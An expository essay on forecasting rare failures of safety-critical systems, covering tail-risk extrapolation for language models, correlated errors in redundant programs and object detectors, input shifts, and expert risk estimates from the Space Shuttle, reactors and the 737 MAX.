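A statistical forecast might seem to avoid the need for a list. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, study a method that Jones and colleagues proposed in 2025 for forecasting the worst failures of an AI system from a test that contains no failures at all. Engineers give each test input a score for how close the system came to failing. They take the highest scores and fit a straight line to the relation

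$$\log S(\tau) \approx a\tau + b$$

where S(τ) is the share of inputs that score above τ, and a and b are the numbers that fit the line. Extending the line gives the score to expect from inputs far rarer than any in the test.

The forecast depends on the test containing the kinds of input that will score highest in use. Schwarzer and Niekum give the example of a prompt type that occurs once in a hundred million prompts and makes a chat model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none of these, while ten billion prompts in use would contain about a hundred. The line would describe only the ordinary prompts, and the forecast could be far too low. If scores on common inputs carry little information about rare ones, a better forecasting method cannot supply what is missing.

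Schwarzer and Niekum also tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, scoring each prompt by the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, which they chose to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low for another 2,050 prompts.

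This result does not isolate the effect of a missing kind of input, because the forecast also comes out too low if the highest scores rise faster than a straight line, even when the test is representative. Random variation usually makes this method's forecast too high, so the errors sometimes offset each other, but engineers cannot count on that when a whole kind of input is missing.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose retraining the model so that its risk scores are easier to forecast. In two artificial settings, a password game and a grid with rare traps, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. The training repeatedly splits a large set of inputs into a small test and a larger simulated deployment, and uses the errors to adjust the model. It can therefore use rare inputs that a small test would lack, but only if the large set contains them.

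A more favourable result comes from *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026). It estimates the chance that the worst of n new queries will exceed a risk limit τ:

$$P(\text{worst query exceeds } \tau) = 1 - P(\text{risk of one query} \le \tau)^n$$

The estimate was reliable in a trial with 7,725 queries, 25 versions each of 309 harmful requests. A random 30 per cent of the queries formed the test, and the rest represented deployment. If the split treated each version separately, the test had about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one version of every request. The trial is therefore good evidence that the method works when the test includes the same kinds of request as deployment, but it could show little about what happens when the test is missing one.

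Engineers can also miss a failure mode by defining failure too narrowly. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) forecasts how many failures users will see by multiplying a failure probability by the number of queries. It compares three definitions of failure: harmful replies only, harmful replies plus any failure to refuse, and both of these plus gibberish. The models' relative failure rates changed with the definition. For the runway-sign system, engineers who counted only missing warnings as failures would record a late warning as a success, however many signs they tested.

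### How the three views can respond

Specialists who prefer a safety case to a failure rate can point out that reviewers can challenge assumptions once they are written down. Reviewers would reject the assumption that pedestrians cross only at crosswalks, for example. After the school-bus failures, they would also re-examine related claims, such as those about emergency vehicles stopped at the roadside. But they cannot challenge an assumption that nobody recognised as one, and a safety case does not measure how many failure modes remain undiscovered.

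Defenders of a probability over the expected inputs can reasonably reply that their definition does not need a list of failure modes, because it counts every wrong answer, whatever the cause. A representative sample will contain each kind of input in proportion to how often it occurs. If 1 sign in 200 is faded, a sample of about 600 encounters has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one faded sign, by the same arithmetic as for failure-free tests.

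Engineers do not need to find every rare kind of sign, either. With an allowance of 2 in 10,000, a kind of sign that occurs once in 100,000 encounters cannot alone make the detector fail its objective, even if the detector misses it every time, though many such kinds together could. The reply is weak for catastrophic conditions, where an input that occurs once in a million hours may be a thousand times too common. Engineers also have to obtain a representative sample, which is hard to confirm for conditions that nobody has thought of.

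Supporters of the Bayesian view can include the possibility of a missing mode in their doubt about the claim. Testing reduces that doubt only if the tests could trigger the mode. Assessors might give a 10 per cent chance that the detector always misses some unlisted kind of sign. If no such sign appears in 15,000 test encounters, a clean result is equally likely whether or not the weakness exists, so the doubt stays at 10 per cent. Assessors could base the starting figure on the record of comparable products, much as Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini propose for past approvals. Waymo filed at least three recalls for driving behaviour between December 2025 and June 2026, so a doubt of only 1 per cent would be hard to defend for a similar new driving system.

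## Are the errors independent, and do the inputs stay the same?

Even with a complete list of failure modes, engineers need two more assumptions to turn test results for the runway-sign system into a failure probability. The first is that the detector's misses are independent, which lets engineers multiply their probabilities. The second is that the detector will receive the same mix of inputs in service as it did in the test.

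### Twelve pictures of one sign

In Pai's calculation, a detector that misses the sign in 10 per cent of pictures leaves about 5 signs in 100,000 unconfirmed, and the objective allows 20. The calculation assumes that the misses are independent, but the twelve pictures of a sign show the same paint in the same light. If the detector always either finds the sign in all twelve pictures or misses it in all twelve, 1 sign in 10 goes unconfirmed.

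A less extreme case is almost as bad. Suppose the detector always misses 1 per cent of signs because they are badly faded, and independently misses each of the others in 9.1 per cent of pictures. The average miss rate is still 10 per cent, but at least 1 sign in 100 goes unconfirmed, which is 50 times the objective. The signs that aren't badly faded add only about 3 in 100,000 to the unconfirmed rate.

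A correlation coefficient measures how strongly two events go together. It is 0 for independent misses and 1 for misses that always coincide. In the example with faded signs, the coefficient for two pictures of the same sign is only 0.09. The table compares this with other patterns of misses. In the second and third rows, each sign has its own miss rate, and the rates are spread smoothly around 10 per cent (a beta distribution).

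| Pattern of misses | Correlation between two pictures of a sign | Unconfirmed signs per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 5 |
| Miss rate varies slightly between signs | 0.01 | 18 |
| Miss rate varies more | 0.09 | 680 |
| 1% of signs always missed | 0.09 | 1,003 |
| All twelve pictures succeed or fail together | 1 | 10,000 |

A correlation of 0.01 is enough to use up nearly all the allowance. The result changes by a factor of 2,000 from the first row to the last, although the detector's miss rate per picture is the same in every row.

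A test that counts misses on unrelated pictures cannot distinguish these cases. If engineers took one picture from each of 26,393 encounters, the sample size that Pai derives, they would measure a miss rate of about 10 per cent in each case. If they kept all twelve pictures from each encounter, which requires no extra flights, they would find about 264 unconfirmed signs in the fourth case, where the objective allows about 5.

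### Why difficult inputs weaken redundancy

The same assumption matters when engineers add a second component. Suppose two detectors each leave 1 sign in 100 unconfirmed, and the warning sounds if either confirms the sign. A fault tree that treats them as independent gives 1 missed warning in 10,000 signs. If both fail on the same faded signs, the true figure is 1 in 100, the same as with one detector.

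Separate development does not solve this problem. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, considered all the programs that a population of programmers might write to the same specification. For each input x, they defined θ(x) as the share of those programs that would fail on it. If someone picks two programs at random, the chance that both fail on x is θ(x) squared. Averaged over all inputs, this gives:

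$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

E is the average over the inputs that occur in use, and Var is the variance, which measures how much θ differs between inputs. The first term on the right is the product of the two separate failure rates. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if practically every input is equally difficult. If difficulty varies, the joint failure rate is therefore higher than the product of the separate rates, even if the programmers never communicate.

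Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition, each coin has a 40 per cent chance of landing tails, and under another, each has a 60 per cent chance. If both conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time. If the coins were independent, both would land tails 25 per cent of the time. They actually do so 26 per cent of the time, the average of 16 per cent under the first condition and 36 per cent under the second.

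The difference can be much larger when failures are rare. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the average program fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000. About 99 per cent of inputs cause no program to fail, and even the hardest cause only one program in ten to fail. Two programs would fail together about 145 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. To get the failure probability of a majority vote below one in a billion, engineers would need seventeen programs, instead of the five they would need under independence. Eckhardt and Lee had to invent the distribution of difficulty because almost no data existed.

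The formula also applies to the twelve pictures, with signs in place of inputs and pictures in place of programs. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation coefficient could describe joint failures adequately. The table supports their doubt, since two patterns that both have a correlation of 0.09 lead to different numbers of unconfirmed signs, 680 and 1,003.

Voting can even make a miss more likely. If 60 per cent of possible detectors would miss a faded sign at dusk, a majority vote of three randomly chosen detectors would miss it about 65 per cent of the time. But the formula describes an average over many pairs, and a particular pair may do better. A camera may miss a sign because its paint has faded, while a stored map lacks signs added since its last update. Engineers therefore have better reason to expect few joint failures from that pair than from two cameras.

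### Programs written separately

Knight and Leveson ran the classic experiment, published in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system from the same specification, and were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor, and had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it.

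They then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9 per cent of inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed together, and on two of those inputs, eight did. If the failures had been independent, the programs' separate failure rates would imply only about 126 inputs with more than one failure, so Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 per cent confidence level.

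About half of the faults affected more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two. Programs from both universities shared faults, and Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was responsible.

Knight and Leveson acknowledged that their result might not extend to other applications. The programs were also short, at 327 to 1,004 lines. They concluded that redundancy might help less than theory predicted, not that it was useless. Some supporters of the method criticised the work, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* they complained that those critics had described it inaccurately.

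In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with coding agents, which are language models with tools for writing and running programs, and got similar results. They gave the agents the original specification. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 combinations produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests. Two or more programs failed on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently.

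The most common mistake was again geometrical. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle through all three. For a long, flat triangle, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that covers the points. The mistake appeared in all three languages and with several agents, so using a different language or supplier did not guarantee different failures.

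Voting still helped when Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and took the majority answer. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68 per cent of groups never failed, compared with 56 per cent of single programs. The worst group failed 419 times, because a majority vote cannot correct a mistake that two of the three programs share. Engineers can therefore expect some benefit from redundancy, but they cannot justify multiplying the programs' failure rates.

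### Networks that fail on the same inputs

Object detectors also share errors. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, ran several detectors on 2,000 pictures from a driving simulator. They counted missed objects and false detections, and calculated how often all the detectors in a group were wrong together.

The figures for each pair also set an upper limit on how often both detectors would err if their errors were independent. The share of cases in which both erred plus the share in which at least one erred equals the sum of their separate error rates. Under independence, both would err at a rate equal to the product of those rates, which for a given sum is largest when the two rates are equal. The last column shows this maximum.

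| Pair of detectors | Both wrong (measured) | Both wrong (maximum under independence) |
|---|---|---|
| FCOS and SSD | 7.1% | 3.9% |
| YOLOv8n and RT-DETR | 9.6% | 3.4% |
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n | 14.5% | 3.6% |
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv5n | 15.6% | 4.1% |

The first pair had the fewest shared errors of the 21 that Nagao and Machida tested, but still nearly twice the maximum possible if their errors were independent. The last two pairs combine detectors from the same family and shared about four times that maximum. When they combined five different detectors, Nagao and Machida found that all five were wrong in 4.4 per cent of cases. Five independent detectors that each erred a fifth of the time would all be wrong in about 0.03 per cent of cases.

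These percentages may not carry over to real cameras. The simulator labelled every object automatically, possibly including some that were barely visible, which every detector would miss. That could exaggerate the overlap in errors compared with a test limited to objects a person could see. But barely visible objects are also an example of unequal difficulty, and a real detector will encounter distant and half-hidden objects too.

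Studies of other kinds of model have also found correlated errors. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that the errors of two neural networks that predicted house prices were strongly correlated. In *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025), five language models answered 500 calculation problems, and the correlations between their patterns of right and wrong answers ranged from about 0.38 to 0.65.

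A correlation of that size would matter a great deal for rare failures. If two components each fail on 1 per cent of inputs and their failures have a correlation of 0.4, they fail together on about 0.41 per cent of inputs, 41 times the 0.01 per cent expected under independence. A correlation measured on calculation problems may not hold for sign detectors, but there is no good reason to assume zero either.

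*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were substantially more correlated between models that were individually accurate, and between models with the same developer or underlying architecture. A manufacturer that chooses the two best available models for a redundant system may therefore choose two that make similar mistakes.

### When the mix of inputs changes

Eckhardt and Lee's calculation assumes that inputs keep arriving with the same frequencies. For a sign detector, a new timetable alone may change those frequencies.

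Suppose the runway-sign component leaves 1 sign in 10,000 unconfirmed by day and 8 in 10,000 at night. If s is the share of signs that aircraft meet at night, the overall failure probability is:

$$P(\text{no confirmation}) = \frac{(1-s)\times 1 + s\times 8}{10{,}000}$$

With 10 per cent of signs at night, the result is 1.7 in 10,000, which is within the objective of 2. If the airline adds evening flights and the share rises to 30 per cent, the result is 3.1 in 10,000, even though the network, the camera and the threshold are unchanged. The component stops meeting its objective when the share passes one seventh, or about 14 per cent.

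The runway-alignment tests by Paul and colleagues allow a similar calculation with measured losses. If the share of night pictures rose from 10 to 30 per cent, the average loss for their network trained only on afternoon pictures would rise from about 10 to about 23.

Measurements of such a change in service are hard to find. Nagao and Machida recently simulated one by running the same detector with the camera in different positions. The detector's mean average precision was 0.522 with the camera in the centre of the vehicle. It fell to about 0.39 with the camera 30 centimetres to either side, and at 60 centimetres it was 0.206 on the left and 0.243 on the right.

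Part of that fall probably comes from the scoring. Nagao and Machida scored the detector's results from every camera against the objects visible from the centre. A camera farther to the side sees some objects in a different place and others not at all, so the detector could lose points even when it correctly described its own image. The experiment is a reason to retest a detector when its camera is moved, but it doesn't show how much worse the detector itself became.

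If the share of night flights changes, engineers can recalculate the average, because they already have a figure for each condition. This does not work if the condition itself changes, for example if an airport installs lamps of a different colour. The old night figure may then be wrong, and engineers need new test pictures to measure a new one.

### Which remedies replace judgement

Pai requires testing on complete sequences, so engineers don't have to assume that pictures of one sign are independent. They must still judge whether the signs in the test represent those in service. The encounters should also come from many airports, because a hundred passes by the same sign may reveal little more than one pass.

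For redundant components, engineers can run both on the same inputs and count joint failures. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes a measure called "redundancy effectiveness", which is the improvement that voting achieves divided by the improvement expected if failures were independent. Joint failures of the two components with a correlation of 0.4 are 41 times as common as independence predicts, yet their redundancy effectiveness would still be about 60 per cent. A safety assessment therefore needs the joint failure rate itself.

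Engineers can measure how often components fail together only if joint failures are common enough to count. Two independent components that each failed in one hour out of 30,000 would fail together in about one hour out of a billion. Engineers could test the separate rates, but confirming the joint rate would take billions of hours. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such levels, and that subjective arguments are too weak to replace them. This is a serious objection to using two similar networks to meet the limit for catastrophic failures.

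Fixing the failures found in testing can also make components more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version more reliable but may reduce the diversity between them. If developers retrain two sign detectors on the same set of missed signs, both may improve on those signs but keep the same weakness on signs nobody collected. Engineers should measure joint failures again on new data after retraining.

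Monitoring can replace the assumption that the mix stays the same, at least for measurable conditions. An airline can read its share of night flights from the timetable and act before the share reaches 14 per cent. Pai also wants engineers to consider how long they expect the input distribution to remain stable, which would give them a date for checking it again.

A system can also monitor conditions during operation. In the self-parking car studied by Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, current measurements of rain, fog and light go into a Bayesian network, a model that connects conditions and outcomes through probabilities. The network estimates how likely the pedestrian detector is to work correctly, and how uncertain that estimate is. Engineers then no longer have to judge whether conditions will change, but they still have to judge which changes matter. They choose the conditions to measure,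 and may again leave out faded paint. They also set the boundaries, such as 0.77 centimetres of rain per hour for heavy rain.

Restricting the operational design domain is the most direct remedy. If the manufacturer approves the runway-sign component only for daylight, the failure probability falls to 1 in 10,000, whatever the airline's timetable. Someone then has to decide when daylight ends and make sure that crews or software apply the limit. The failure probability falls because the difficult signs no longer count, but crews that taxi at night lose their backup. The restricted system gives them no warnings, whereas the unrestricted one would miss only 8 signs in 10,000. The restriction therefore improves safety only if the airline avoids taxiing at night, provides another safeguard, or has reason to think that crews would rely too much on a less reliable warning.

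## How well do experts estimate rare failures?

When failures are too rare to count in a test, experts have to estimate their probability from experience. In the Bayesian approach, this estimate is a prior that tests must then correct, which is more reasonable if experts are good at estimating rare events. The evidence on how good they are comes mainly from spacecraft, nuclear reactors, conventional aircraft and fields such as public health, not from machine learning.

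### The Space Shuttle

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the 1986 breakup of the Space Shuttle Challenger, which killed its crew of seven. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported that estimates of the probability of losing a Shuttle and its crew on one flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher probabilities, and management gave the very low ones. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

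The science website Big Think gives the Shuttle's final record as two losses in 135 missions, or about 1.5 per cent. If management's figure had been right, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million. At 1 in 100, it would have been 39 per cent. Hindsight may have influenced the engineers' figures, because Feynman was writing after the first loss, so the later flights are a fairer test. After losing Challenger on the 25th flight, NASA lost one more Shuttle, Columbia, in the next 110, which is close to what a rate of 1 in 100 would predict.

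But engineers also disagreed among themselves. For the Shuttle's main engines, Feynman reported these estimates of the probability of failure:

| Who made the estimate | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

The highest of the engineers' estimates of the risk from the Space Shuttle's engines was at least 100 times the lowest. The flight record is weak evidence of who was right, because the engines caused neither of the two Shuttle losses. Even if they had destroyed a Shuttle on an average of one mission in 100, there would have been a 26 per cent chance of no such loss in 135 missions.

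Feynman preferred to start from past failures. The range safety officer, Louis Ullian, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 rocket flights, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was reasonable for mature rockets, and that special care might bring it slightly below 1 in 100. For the main engines, he noted 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of operation, only three of them in the second half. He guessed that there would be at least one surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. Each engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so his guess amounts to 1 in 500 per engine per mission. This figure also depends on judgement, but another engineer can see where and dispute it.

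NASA officials rejected the comparison with uncrewed rockets and contrasted "numerical probability usage" with "engineering judgment". Feynman asked why managers and engineers judged the risk so differently if judgement was to replace numbers.

He also described how success made officials less strict. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded a rubber seal in one of the boosters to a depth of one-third of its radius. In an experiment, a seal had failed only when someone cut it a full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. But the designers had not intended the seals to erode at all, and nobody understood why the erosion varied between flights. Engineers could make the same mistake if the runway-sign system confirmed a faded sign with exactly six positive reports out of twelve. The crew would get its warning, but the six missed pictures would be a reason to investigate.

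### Risks that the estimates left out

*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used NASA's later risk model and 30 years of flight experience to recalculate the risk of the early Shuttle missions. It estimated the risk on the first flight at about 1 in 12. Earlier analyses had given figures from 1 in 35 to 1 in 10,000, according to a comparison in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014).

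By this calculation, even the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was too optimistic for the early flights. But the hindsight figure comes from a model. If the risk was 1 in 12, NASA would have expected to lose about two Shuttles in the first 25 flights. It lost one, which is consistent with that risk but also with a much lower one.

Benjamin and colleagues attribute much of the gap to risks that analysts did not know about or did not take seriously enough. They estimate that the real risk just before the Challenger flight was about five times what a detailed assessment at the time would have found.

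They found a similar gap for nuclear reactors. The Reactor Safety Study, the first full modern risk assessment of reactors, predicted one core meltdown per 20,000 years of reactor operation. Three happened worldwide in about 15,000 years of operation (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima), four times the predicted rate. If the prediction had been right, the chance of three or more meltdowns would have been about 4 per cent. This is fairly good evidence that the estimate was too low, but the study covered American reactors, and two of the three accidents happened elsewhere.

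Benjamin and colleagues also looked mainly at programmes with a history of accidents or near misses. Such programmes are more likely to have underestimated their risks, so a factor of four or five may not be typical of all technologies.

### How pilots were expected to respond on the 737 MAX

MCAS, the system that contributed to the Boeing 737 MAX's two fatal crashes, was conventional software with no learned component. It followed a fixed rule, pushing the aircraft's nose down in manual flight with the flaps retracted whenever either of two sensors indicated that the wing met the air at too steep an angle.

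According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing rated unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". MCAS moved the stabiliser, a surface on the tail, and Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement, counter it immediately and follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser. Boeing used the same assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA guidance.

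Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but did not simulate the faulty sensor that could cause this. On the real flights, a false sensor reading also made the control column shake and set off warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, so the crews had to recognise several problems at once instead of the one in the simulator.

The crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. The NTSB compared both flights with an earlier one on which the Indonesian aircraft had the same fault and landed safely. On the earlier flight, the captain switched off the electric trim, tried it again, then switched it off for good and continued with manual trim. On the next flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew fully countered all but the last few inputs. The three crews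 responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed.

Three flights are enough to reject the assumption that trained crews will reliably respond at once, though they are too few to estimate how often crews respond late, and the NTSB was working from preliminary information. The assumption supported the severity rating. A catastrophic rating would have set a far stricter objective and ruled out a design in which one faulty sensor could cause the accident.

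The runway-sign system's minor rating depends on a similar assumption, that the pilots will usually see the sign themselves. A useful simulator test would include the distractions that the system is supposed to compensate for, because engineers would learn little about when the crew needs a warning if they tested only attentive pilots.

### Scoring experts before using their estimates

Structured elicitation is a way of testing experts before relying on them. Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed a version called the Classical Model, which Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, describe and test. It works as follows:

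1. An analyst collects calibration questions, often about ten, from the experts' own field. The experts don't know the answers, but the analyst knows them or soon will.
2. For each question, every expert gives three values. The expert thinks the true answer has a 5 per cent chance of being below the first, a 50 per cent chance of being below the second and a 95 per cent chance of being below the third.
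3. The analyst scores each expert's calibration, which Colson and Cooke prefer to call statistical accuracy. The score depends on whether the true answers fall within the stated ranges as often as they should.
4. The analyst also scores informativeness, which is higher when an expert concentrates the probability in narrower ranges.
5. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, and may exclude experts whose accuracy is below a cut-off.
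6. The experts answer the questions of real interest, and the analyst takes a weighted average of their probability distributions.

The three values divide the possible answers into four ranges. For an accurate expert, about 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of true answers should fall in them. With N questions, the analyst compares the observed shares s with the expected shares p:

$$D = 2N\sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}$$

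A range that contains no true answers adds nothing to the sum. The accuracy score is approximately the probability that an accurate expert would get a D at least this large by chance. The analyst calculates it from the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

Suppose two engineers, A and B, estimate the chance that the runway-sign component will fail to meet its objective by leaving more than 2 signs in 10,000 unconfirmed. The analyst first asks them for the miss rates of earlier detectors in ten conditions, such as fog or low sun. A gives wide ranges and B gives narrow ones. The answers and informativeness scores in this example are invented.

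| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True answers in the four ranges | 0, 5, 4, 1 | 2, 3, 2, 3 |
| D | 1.5 | 10.6 |
| Statistical accuracy | 0.68 | 0.014 |
| Informativeness | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Product of the two scores | 0.34 | 0.021 |
| Weight | 94% | 6% |
| Estimated chance that the component fails its objective | 30% | 1% |

Half of the true answers fell outside B's 90 per cent ranges. B is three times as informative as A but only about one-fiftieth as accurate, so it gets little weight. A simple average of the two estimates gives a 15.5 per cent chance of failing the objective, while the weighted average gives 28 per cent. An analyst who set the cut-off above 0.014 would exclude B and use A's 30 per cent.

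### Whether the scoring improves estimates

About three quarters of the 530 experts reviewed in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) would fail a test of statistical accuracy at the usual 5 per cent level. The experts served on 49 panels and answered 580 calibration questions. Cooke also wrote in the magazine *Resources* that good forecasting does not correlate with citations or status. If so, a regulator cannot treat an assessor's reputation as evidence that their probabilities are accurate.

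Combining experts' estimates helps, but accuracy depends on how they are combined. In one panel, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' median estimates was 533, while the median of their combined probability distributions was close to 200. Cooke (2026) found in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* that averages of single-number forecasts can become less accurate as more experts are added, because extreme errors are too common to average out.

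Cooke and colleagues set the weights using 80 per cent of each panel's calibration questions and tested them on the rest. Weighting by performance beat equal weighting in 42 of the 49 panels, and the combined score for accuracy and informativeness was typically 1.63 times higher. The gain came from narrower ranges, while average statistical accuracy was slightly lower, at 0.43 against 0.54 with equal weighting. That trade is questionable in a safety assessment, because a wide range may be the only sign that a failure probability could be unacceptably high.

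The gain in single-number predictions is also smaller than it first appears. Cooke and colleagues report that performance weighting improved on the average of the experts' middle estimates by 65 per cent. That figure comes from an error ratio of 1.65, which means the errors were about 39 per cent smaller. Combining the experts' full distributions with equal weights already made the errors about 32 per cent smaller, so performance weighting reduced the remaining error by only about 12 per cent.

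Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, questioned whether the method encourages experts to report their beliefs honestly and whether it works on questions other than those used to set the weights. He examined 14 panels by removing one question at a time, recalculating the weights and predicting the missing answer. Performance weighting did better in nine, which could easily be due to chance. Lin and Cheng used a similar approach and found a significant advantage for performance weighting across 28 panels, but none when they extended the analysis to 40.

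Colson and Cooke reply that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weighting. In their example, one expert puts a coin's chance of heads at 80 per cent and another puts it at 20 per cent. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both experts deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast is 50 per cent. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert gets four times the second's weight. The forecast for heads then rises to 68 per cent, which leaves only a 32 per cent chance for the removed tail. Removing a head causes the opposite error.

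The bias is real, but the example also shows how much one question can change the weights. Colson and Cooke acknowledge that removing one question can change an expert's accuracy score by a factor of three or more. Their test, which also used 80 per cent of the questions to set the weights, favoured performance weighting in 26 of 33 panels. The later review of 49 panels includes those 33, so it is not a separate confirmation, and Cooke is an author of both studies.

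None of these tests establishes how well experts estimate very rare events. Ten questions can show that an expert's 90 per cent ranges are too narrow, but not whether the same expert's "one in a million" should be one in ten thousand. Colson and Cooke also note that researchers rarely observe the true answers to the questions of real interest, which is why they test the method on calibration questions.

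### Applying these results to learned components

Applying the Shuttle, reactor and panel results described here to a sign detector is an extrapolation, because none of them compared experts' failure probabilities for learned components with what later happened. There are also reasons to expect experts to find learned components harder to assess.

Engineers who assess machine-learning components have fewer comparable systems to learn from than Feynman, who could start from thousands of rocket flights. Benjamin and colleagues found that the early risk of the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets was about ten times the known risk, and that of the American Atlas about three times. Early and known risk were almost the same for Delta, which engineers developed from the earlier Thor rocket, because they had already found and replaced Thor's unreliable parts. A new sign detector may have the same architecture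 as an old one but different weaknesses, because a detector's weaknesses also depend on its training images.

Retraining can also make an estimate out of date, as a design change did for the Shuttle. After NASA stopped using Freon to apply insulating foam to the external tank, more debris struck the spacecraft, and total risk rose by about 80 per cent according to the hindsight model. Developers may retrain a detector much more often than NASA redesigned the Shuttle. They can rerun the same tests each time, but those tests may not include the rare pictures on which the new version does worse.

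Experts improve when they find out that they were wrong, which takes a long time with rare failures. Hamlin found that the Shuttle's risk barely fell during the first 25 flights because NASA had not addressed the main causes of that risk. The risk fell significantly only after events such as the two accidents. A runway-sign component that failed exactly as often as permitted would fail to confirm one sign in about 2,500 flights, and usually nobody would notice because the pilots would see the sign themselves.

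Engineers' estimates are easier to test for learned components. Developers can hold back pictures from several airports, ask engineers to predict the detector's miss rate on them, and check the answers the same day. This would give the engineers regular practice and the analyst plenty of calibration questions. But it would only measure their skill at predicting common errors in photographed conditions, so an engineer could score well and still overlook faded signs.

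Commercial pressure may be harder to correct. Feynman thought that NASA's management exaggerated the Shuttle's reliability "to the point of fantasy", whether for internal or external consumption. In their report on the 737 MAX, Democrats on the House Transportation Committee examined competitive pressure and conflicts of interest in the certification process. Scoring experts on calibration questions does not remove such pressure. An engineer whose employer needs approval could answer every question honestly and then give too low a failure rate for the new detector, because nobody will be able to check it for years.

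### Refusing to give a number

Someone still has to decide whether to approve a system, even with these good reasons to distrust an expert's estimate of its failure probability. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, call the use of expert judgement in engineering and decision-making "inevitable". According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster*, NASA preferred to seek reliability through design and excluded quantitative risk analysis. It still had to judge before every launch whether the risk was acceptable.

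Boeing's rating made sense only if nearly all crews would respond in time, but it gave no figure for how many would. If the engineers had written "99 per cent of crews will respond within a few seconds", a reviewer could have asked for a simulator test with all the warnings active. Feynman could challenge the figure of 1 in 100,000 because managers had stated it and he could work out what it implied.

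People can also trust a stated number more than they should, as they did with management's figure. This is a reason to ask experts for a range and its basis. If engineers can say only that a failure probability lies between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000, a regulator with an objective of 1 in 10,000 knows that their judgement alone can't show that the system meets it.
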